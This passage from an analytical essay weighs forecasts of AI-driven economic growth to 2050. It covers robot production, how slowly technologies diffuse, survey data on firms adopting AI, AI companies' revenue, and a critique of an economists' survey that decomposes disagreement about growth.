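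Better solar technology could greatly change this. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how quickly an energy system could produce the energy needed to build it. Present solar panels take about a year. Binder designs a much lighter system that only has to last one year, using a type of cell that nobody yet makes at scale. It could double in about ten days to a month, even counting the factories that build it. This is the best argument for very short doubling times, but it covers only energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder says their potential growth rates are harder to work out from first principles.

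Chips caused the sharpest disagreement among Binder's readers. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, because he thinks one $425,000 installation could replace more than a hundred workers. That comparison depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which could plausibly fall anywhere within a 10,000-fold range. Binder tested costs ten times higher, and he accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, at least until AI became more efficient.

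One reader argued that money may not be able to speed up a complex industry with long lead times, and that chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings, if not at the first. The reader also thought chips could soon limit AI in practice more than money or energy does. Another cited memory chips as an example of a supply crunch. Binder replied that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but he hadn't studied this in detail. This is a gap in the model, because an average over all electronics can't show how fast the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines could grow. The most advanced chips need these machines, which print very fine patterns with short-wavelength light. Production of less advanced chips would be easier to scale up.

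Construction delays lower the peak growth rate, and so can permits if they only make each project take longer. A fixed limit on how much anyone may build instead makes the growth rate keep falling. If a region with 100 power plants approves ten more each year, its supply grows 10% in the first year, about 5% a year after a decade and 2.5% after three decades. Such a limit would eventually hold growth near its present rate, however productive the robots were.

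Binder expects such rules to fail because construction would move to another state or country, and the profits would be enormous. That seems likely in the long run. But another country would also need chips, machine tools and a large power supply, so restrictions in a few leading economies could delay construction by years, and even a five-year delay would make a large difference by 2050.

Demand could also run out. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy all these goods if people remained in charge. Others answered that states could spend without limit on an arms race, though that isn't the prosperity most people mean by growth. But ordinary demand would last for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

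### Robots at the end of 2026

All of these calculations assume robots that can do any physical job. If robots can do only some of them, people become the bottleneck again. Binder notes that if people had to keep one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task and production could still grow twentyfold. The arithmetic is the same as in the sheds example, and it assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining task. If robots could do only half of physical tasks, the same reasoning implies that production could only double. Of all the obstacles, a lack of capable robots could do the most to keep growth near 2%.

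Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast from a tiny base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Manufacturers also made 570,000 robotic arms, the established kind of factory robot, but production of those was doubling only every eight years.

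The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025. That growth would be slightly slower than doubling every six months.

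Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier. China accounted for 77.9% of them, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports that another research firm, Frost & Sullivan, put sales for the same six months at 36,000. The firms' totals differ by almost half, but all of them show rapid growth.

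Most of these robots are not used in manufacturing. Most of the growth came from robots that serve or entertain the public, according to Counterpoint. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Unitree sells mainly to researchers, schools and hobbyists. The most useful work may be in pharmacies, where Galbot's robots have moved from a trial to daily operation. In factories and warehouses, humanoids are still mostly being tested, though Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

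Some humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Frost & Sullivan's figures of $540 million in revenue and 36,000 sales imply an average price of $15,000. Full-sized, more capable machines cost far more, with estimates from about $100,000 to the low hundreds of thousands. Tesla is aiming for a price of $20,000 for its Optimus robot.

Reliability matters at least as much as price. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks only if it works day and night at human speed. If it works 2,000 hours a year at half that speed, payback takes a year. A $100,000 robot with the same performance takes more than three years to pay for itself, and longer if a person has to watch it. Shipment numbers don't show how well robots work, because a robot can be good enough for a theme park but not for a car factory.

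Binder argues that hardware doesn't hold robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. So a machine under competent control can do skilled work with crude hands, and AI is now learning to provide that control. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This is a good argument that many jobs don't need humanlike hands, but it doesn't show how fast or how reliably machines would do them. By Binder's own account, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

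Denain and Rivière ask how many capable humanoid robots the world could make by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027 and ordinary people ran the factories. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and often two years or more elsewhere. Making ten million robots a year would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts for humanoid robots would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if all of the current supply went to humanoids, it would limit production to about 500,000 a year. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse because they need many actuators. Tesla's current design has around 50 in each hand. But reducers don't need the extreme precision of chips, and Chinese firms are already expanding production.

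Denain and Rivière conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. An industry can speed up sharply when a country reorganises around it. In the Second World War, the growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. IDC expects only a little over 750,000 humanoids in 2030. Even that requires shipments to nearly double every year from their 2026 level, without any sudden leap in what robots can do.

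## How long the economy takes to adopt a technology

Economists use the term diffusion for the spread of a technology from first availability to wide and effective use. A car company could buy a thousand capable robots in one year and still need several more years to redesign its assembly lines around them. An insurer that buys AI software could likewise need years to redesign how it handles paperwork. Electricity took about forty years to raise productivity substantially. If AI takes as long, much of its effect will come after 2050, however capable the systems are by 2030.

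### From a new method to a changed organisation

Forecasts often give a single date for the arrival of advanced AI, which merges events that can be decades apart. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, separates four stages. It is by Kapoor and Narayanan, the two computer scientists who also argue that AI could slow science down. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides of the same title, which are based on the essay.

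| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent a method | Large language models | Computing power, cost, researchers crowding into popular ideas |
| Companies build products on it | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable, testing it in real conditions |
| People start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning, changing habits |
| Organisations, laws and norms change to suit them | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, agreeing on new rules |

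A forecaster can be right about how a technology will develop but wrong about how it will affect society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan call his technical predictions eerily accurate in a guide to their essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Kokotajlo has accepted that his predictions about the effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

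Invention and adoption also depend on each other. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AI 2027, where a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Kapoor and Narayanan's account, in which research and everyday use improve each other. If researchers can't make much progress without feedback from users, slow adoption also slows invention.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

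The standard example is a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. The economist Robert Solow had remarked that computers appeared everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that David looked at electricity to see whether a delay before productivity rises is a normal part of how major technologies spread.

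In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, so they gained little.

The large gains came when each machine had its own small electric motor. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work and build the factory around a production line. Kapoor and Narayanan add that workers got more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train people differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment. Productivity showed little benefit for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened in 1882.

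Counting forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2062, but one case is a poor basis for a date. Electricity also faced some obstacles that AI doesn't. Companies had to build power stations and lay cables, and a factory owner with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it. An office with computers and an internet connection can start using AI today. David's main lesson still applies, because the office will probably gain little if it keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals and only uses AI to fill in the forms faster.

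### The speed limits in "AI as Normal Technology"

Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal" technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think most of the obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology itself, so better AI will not remove them.

Safety is the clearest reason for slow adoption. One review covered about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, and mistakes can be serious. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly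 on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before then.

Doctors can also be sued for malpractice, and regulators supervise medical devices. The AI as Normal Technology guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

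The need for real-world testing also slows adoption. DeepMind's AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because it was too dangerous to let thousands of cars that drove badly learn from crashes on public roads. In ordinary firms, much of the knowledge that AI would need is in employees' heads, and privacy rules may stop firms from sharing what their AI has learned with each other.

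Some institutions hardly change. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and roads. For ordinary office work, Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on how little people use AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made people about 25% more productive while they used it.

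Those figures are now two years old, and low use can change quickly when the obstacle is a badly designed product. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to select a suitable model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to change their habits or learn anything. A good deal of office software could spread this way, although a hospital can't adopt a diagnostic system so easily.

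Kapoor and Narayanan don't describe what 2035 or 2045 will look like. Asked whether AI could raise growth to 10% a year, they answer "Maybe", and add that it's far from clear how. They point out that growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and mattered because it lasted for decades. Their view therefore allows for a very different world in 2050, though they would not expect growth of 30% a year before then.

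*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. That is logically correct, because we would see slow adoption in the 2020s whether AI is like electricity or will eventually replace nearly all workers. The stronger part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is their list of obstacles to adoption, each of which someone would have to remove.

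### Cotra and Narayanan on the speed limit

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan agree that such a limit would come from AI's need to learn by failing at real tasks. These failures take time to collect, and people are reluctant to be practised on. The two disagree about how much of this practice AI will need.

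Cotra thinks AI companies may be able to do most of the training on games, code and simulations. After ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Narayanan accepted that it would count against his speed limit if skills carried over from games to messy real tasks, or if simulations became truly convincing, but he hadn't seen either happen.

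Narayanan also points to the consequences of errors. An AI that writes research reports is already useful because a person can correct its mistakes, while an AI that shops online may spend money on the wrong thing. He calls this the gap between capability and reliability. Cotra replies that an AI that seems unreliable may really lack one or two particular skills, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If AI reached human level at those, it could become reliable at many jobs without huge amounts of data about each. Narayanan grants that a long wait isn't logically necessary, but he considers it the most likely outcome.

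AI's progress since then doesn't settle this, because its largest gains have been in coding and mathematics, where errors do little harm. A better test, proposed by Narayanan, would be whether AI can learn a job such as drafting a legal complaint, including the conversation with the client, almost entirely in a laboratory.

Narayanan and Cotra disagree partly because they ask different questions. Narayanan asks when AI will have changed the whole economy, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as medicine and law, while Cotra asks where AI will first have explosive effects, which depends on the fastest. She worries that AI companies will put nearly all their effort into AI research and chip design, and sell only enough products to keep going. In that case the rest of the economy would change little until very capable systems arrived, and then change all at once.

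Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to come from real use and that companies have had to work harder on products than they wanted to. He predicts that the effects on everyone else will be gradual no matter what happens inside AI companies. But he named evidence that would substantially change his mind. Cotra asked him to imagine AI companies giving their own systems authority over a broad range of work, including leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money.

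By Anthropic's own index, Claude has since come to lead about a quarter of the company's AI research, under human supervision. That is part of what Cotra described, but research involves a much narrower range of decisions. This is evidence that an AI company can adopt AI very fast, as Cotra feared, but it doesn't show that a hospital or a bank could.

### Getting AI to install itself

AI can do some of the work of fitting AI into a business, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. It can connect old databases, write missing manuals and answer employees' questions about the new system. This work still takes many people. OpenAI, for example, sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

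How much AI could shorten the delay depends on what the delay consists of. Suppose a hospital needs six years to reorganise around AI, with two years of technical work, one of training and three of approvals, contracts and negotiations with staff. If AI made the technical work and training instant, the change would still take three years. Halving the delay would matter a great deal for forecasts of 2050.

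AI also reaches users over networks that already exist. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that this removes a step that slowed the early internet, when people waited years for computers and connections to become affordable. In their view, it has made diffusion only slightly faster, but it feels much faster because people must now decide whether to use each new tool as soon as they hear of it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to the AI as Normal Technology guide, it apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

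Competition could speed up adoption, since firms that use AI well can take customers from those that don't. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, with no old procedures to replace. Competition has less effect where the law protects existing providers. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that in fields such as law, competitors may use AI mainly against each other. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many pages, the courts are no more productive.

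The most radical reply is that growth may accelerate even if the economy outside the AI industry adopts nothing. Suppose an AI industry that makes its own chips, power plants and robots begins at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is only 3% in the first year, but it reaches about 9% in the fourth and 38% in the seventh, with the rest of the economy still growing by 2%.

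This gets around diffusion only if the industry can produce all of its own inputs. Until then, it has to buy some of them from the old economy, and it needs customers or very patient investors to pay for them. If AI products sell slowly, the industry could run out of money before it becomes self-sufficient.

### How many firms use AI

The best data on AI use by US firms come from a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. Goldschlag reports that the share that did rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function", which includes marketing and bookkeeping, and about 18% of firms said they used it. Most of the jump from 10% to 18% came from the new wording.

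| What the survey measures | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Firms using AI in any function | Early May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Firms using AI in any function | July 2026 | 22% |
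| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work or privately | May 2026 | 62% |

The May figure for firms is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the July figure is from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives the 41%, and the 62% comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

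AI use is much more common among individuals than among firms. This is partly because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to use AI. In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Employees also use AI that their firm hasn't adopted. The gap fits the four stages, since one person can try a chatbot in an afternoon.

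*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms using AI use it narrowly. Some 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% report cutting jobs because of it. Firms that use AI more broadly perform better, as the electrification story predicts, but this may simply be because well-run firms are quicker to try new things.

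Firms have also been good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual share at the end of June was in line with this. In the survey that ended in January 2026, 22% expected to be using it within six months, and this prediction was also right. So far there is no sign of a sudden rush that firms did not expect.

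A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months is six percentage points a year. At that pace, 80% of firms would use AI in about ten years. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. If adoption follows a logistic curve, a standard curve of this shape, through these two points, it reaches 80% in about seven years. Both dates fall in the 2030s, but they mark only when firms start using AI. If firms needed another twenty years to reorganise, the main gains would arrive in the 2050s.

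### Revenue, profits and software

Sales of AI are growing much faster than the number of firms that use it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* calculates that the annualised revenue of the main AI companies grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Revenue has kept growing since then, and in August 2026 The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion* and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $105 billion. The Anthropic figure relies on a single unnamed source.

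Kapoor and Narayanan say we should measure how intensively people use AI rather than how many have tried it. Revenue does this better than a yes-or-no survey question, because customers pay more when they use more. The revenue figures are therefore awkward for their argument, as a reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out in reply to the guide. A fairly small group of customers must be using far more AI than they did a year ago.

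The total is still about 0.35% of a $30 trillion US economy, and some of it comes from other countries. But if it doubled every year, it would pass $3 trillion in five years, more than a tenth of today's US output. Unless revenue growth slows sharply before then, AI will become a visible part of the economy by the early 2030s.

Spending on AI also doesn't show how much customers benefit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are now expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Profits are an imperfect measure of the benefit, because if all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to their own customers. Still, early adopters would probably profit before their rivals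 caught up.

Software is the best place to look for larger effects because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A study by He and colleagues (July 2026) also found that coding activity increased much more than software releases. Both studies measure released software as well as coding, whereas METR's trials timed developers on individual tasks.

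Bottleneck tasks can explain a gap of this size. If the 180% and the 30% describe the same projects, they are consistent with coding making up about 36% of the work and everything else, such as testing and deciding what to build, going at its old speed. The missing downloads are a separate problem, because people have limited time to try new programs. Even a firm that removed every internal bottleneck might find few new users. But download counts leave out software that firms write for their own use, which is probably where faster coding helps most.

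### Productivity in the whole economy

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but describes the evidence for the whole economy as early and mixed. We would expect roughly this from the adoption figures. If AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it, and they use it for 3% of their working hours, the economy gains about 0.75%. Spread over three years, that adds only a quarter of a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in productivity growth could easily hide. Even if people used AI for 20% of their working hours, the total gain would be 5%.

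For larger gains, AI has to do more than speed up existing tasks. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were buying it, but growth fell back once everyone had one (a level effect). The dynamo, which generates electricity, had longer-lasting effects because it led to many other inventions and new ways of working. The microscope helped scientists make discoveries. A chatbot that drafts emails is like the light bulb, and its effects would resemble the dynamo's only if firms reorganised around it. If AI proves more like the microscope, it could keep raising growth even where most firms are slow to change.

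## What surveys and markets show about the source of the gap

A forecast of growth in 2050 combines a belief about how capable AI will become with a belief about what capable AI would do to the economy. One person may expect 2% growth because they doubt AI will ever do most jobs, while another may expect AI to do those jobs without changing growth much. They would need different evidence to change their minds. For example, an AI that outperformed every lawyer would surprise only the person who doubted AI's abilities.

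Tom Cunningham, who collected the fourteen forecasts of what AI will add to growth, thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI's abilities will grow. In his view, they differ much less about how quickly firms will adopt AI or how easily its work can replace people's. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," but they found the opposite in their survey.

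### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Answering took eight hours on average.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave each a probability. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

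| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
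| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance engineers | Finishes years of work in months or days | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The other groups gave similar probabilities. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Respondents then forecast US growth, both overall and on the assumption that each scenario came true. These are the medians:

| | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
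|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecasts are consistent with one another. Their median forecasts for the years to 2030 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The average of these, weighted by the probabilities above, is 2.5%. So an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their forecast by less than one percentage point.

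The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more surprising, because by then the economy in the rapid scenario has had at least fifteen years to adjust to machines that outdo people at most mental and physical tasks. The median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%, with an 80% chance that it falls between 1% and 7%. No group's median comes near 30%. The AI experts disagree more among themselves, and a quarter of them expect 10% or more.

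### The reasons they gave

In their written answers, summarised by Karger and colleagues, the economists most often explained their forecasts by slow and uneven adoption. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to produce any clear gain in productivity. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the growth from AI. Some thought shortages of energy and chips, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres, would limit growth. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

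Some economists also feared that in the rapid scenario many people would stop working, which would lower GDP. This is a weak reason for a low forecast, because the loss of workers would reduce output only if machines didn't replace what they had produced. Other economists mentioned war or social collapse, which certainly could lower GDP.

The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the problems with demographics and politics. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, since it might not include production in space, or the United States might no longer exist.

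Most of the economists' reasons would apply even if AI became very capable, which supports Karger and colleagues' interpretation. However, someone who doubts that AI could do a whole job without constant help might also write "adoption will be slow", and that doubt is partly about capability.

### How the variance decomposition works

To measure the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in a set of numbers into parts with different causes. It's easiest to understand as a lottery:

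1. Pick an economist at random.
2. Pick the rapid scenario with the probability that this economist gave it, and otherwise pick the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
3. Draw a growth rate from the range that this economist considered possible in that scenario.

If we repeat this many times, the growth rates for 2030 have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of about 1.5 percentage points. They vary for four reasons:

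| Source of variation | Share for 2030 | Share for 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth in the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where economists disagree with each other, they disagree almost entirely about how much growth a given scenario would bring. The result is similar for the other groups. Among the AI experts, disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 31% of the variation in growth for 2045–2049, and disagreement about the scenario accounts for 0.4%.

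A share of 0.3% is so small that the method looks suspect. Karger and colleagues describe the lottery in a different order, drawing the scenario first, from everyone's pooled probabilities. They then draw an economist, with odds that depend on how likely that economist thought the scenario was. Someone who gave rapid progress 40% is four times as likely to be drawn for that scenario as someone who gave it 10%. This weighting preserves the disagreement about probabilities, and the results are the same as if the economist had been drawn first.

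The share for disagreement about the scenario comes from

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i)\times(m_R-m_S)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that economist $i$ gives to rapid progress, $m_R$ is average forecast growth in the rapid scenario, and $m_S$ is average forecast growth otherwise. If everyone gives the same probability, the term is zero. It grows as the probabilities spread out.

An example in the paper's appendix confirms that the method can detect this disagreement. One hypothetical forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of around 2%. Disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 11% of the variation, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for only 3%.

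In the real survey, the term is tiny mainly because $m_R-m_S$ is small; the published shares imply a gap of only about one percentage point. Even if the economists had disagreed as strongly as possible, with 14% certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen, the share for disagreement about the scenario would have risen to only 5.1% with the same one-point gap. If economists think rapid AI adds only a point to growth, their growth forecasts can't depend much on whether they expect it.

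### Weaknesses of the finding

The 16.1% figure overstates how much economists disagree about the effects of very capable AI. About two-thirds of that figure comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists who disagree about immigration or trade will forecast different growth in every scenario, and the method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects.

It also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, although the economists disagreed most about how likely the slow one was. A quarter of them gave it less than a 17% chance, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Since their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points, this omitted disagreement about capability probably accounts for one or two percent of the total variation. That is several times the reported 0.3%, but far below 16.1%.

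Disagreement about growth in the rapid scenario alone contributes 5.6%, slightly more than the 5.1% that total polarisation about AI's abilities could produce. The shares also imply that economists' forecasts differ from their average by about 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.5 points in the others. So these economists disagree more about growth when they assume very capable AI, and the main finding still holds for them.

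The finding is much less certain for people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues capped the tails of the distributions at 10% growth to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the results. This is a normal precaution, but it treats a forecast of 30% the same as one of 10%. The cap affects the AI experts' results considerably but has little effect on those of most of the economists.

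They also had to drop inconsistent forecasts, including about 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049. People who thought rapid progress was likely gave inconsistent answers more often, so dropping those answers could hide some of the disagreement about capability.

Only 147 of the 4,866 people contacted (3%) completed the survey, and 121 remained after Karger and colleagues checked their qualifications. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel prize winners. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from under-represented regions and experience levels, the results barely changed. But this kind of weighting can't show whether people willing to spend eight hours on a survey think differently about AI from those who ignored the invitation.

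The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions. Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled answers towards the historical average. If so, it would have affected the rapid scenario most, because answers there would otherwise have been furthest from that average.

Finally, people may have imagined different things when they read "rapid". According to the written answers, those who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. If an economist forecasts 3.5% because she expects robots to still be clumsy, her disagreement is about capability, but the decomposition counts it as economic.

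### Two beliefs that multiply

Cunningham compared published forecasts from different camps, whereas Karger and colleagues compared individuals within groups. Both can be right about what they studied.

Published forecasts often start from an assumption about what AI can do. Acemoglu assumes that firms will use AI for under 5% of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume that machines will do everything. Karger and colleagues also say that the sceptics and optimists in this literature share much of their economic theory but apply it to different kinds of AI. AI Frontiers lists the assumptions behind the gap, and the first is about which jobs AI can automate. But people may not believe the assumptions in their own models. Erdil, for example, has doubts about his.

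A simple calculation shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose growth will be 2% unless rapid progress happens, and people differ in how likely they think it is and in how much growth they expect from it. Their average forecasts are:

| | Rapid progress has a 14% chance | Rapid progress has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| It would bring 3.5% growth | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| It would bring 30% growth | 5.9% | 24.4% |

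The median economist in the survey is in the top left cell, and someone who confidently expects explosive growth is in the bottom right. Persuading the economist only that AI will be very capable would add one point, and persuading them only that capable AI would cause explosive growth would add less than four, so the large gap appears only when both beliefs change.

If everyone accepted the bottom row, the argument would be almost entirely about AI's abilities, as Cunningham says. But the survey is good evidence that most of the economists who took part accept the top row, in which AI's abilities hardly matter for growth.

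Growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario could be consistent with the bottleneck models. AI surpasses people at *most* tasks in that scenario, and in these models the remaining tasks can hold growth down for decades. The figure would be harder to explain if AI could do every job, because standard growth models predict very fast growth in that case. A survey that asked about that case would show whether economists doubt that the last tasks will ever be automated or doubt the models themselves.

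### The expert panel

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey, gave a shorter version of the same questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys monthly over three years. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for the years to 2030. The forecast for 2045–2049 was half a percentage point higher, at 3.0%. The two groups contain different people, so this isn't a clean test, but the result fits the finding that opinions about AI's abilities have little effect on economists' growth forecasts.

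*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the panel's more recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

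The experts' medians together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Someone with that view would think AGI probably won't arrive by then, which is a good reason to forecast fairly ordinary growth for the late 2040s. To that extent, the panel supports Cunningham's explanation. But even when they assumed rapid progress by 2030, the panel's economists gave a median growth forecast of only 4.0% for the late 2040s, and its AI experts gave 6.0%.

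In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a reason to expect capable AI sooner than the panel does. It doesn't show whether the experts are also too cautious about growth, because benchmarks measure what AI can do in a test. The first of the survey's growth forecasts that can be checked will be those for average growth from 2025 to 2029.

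### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

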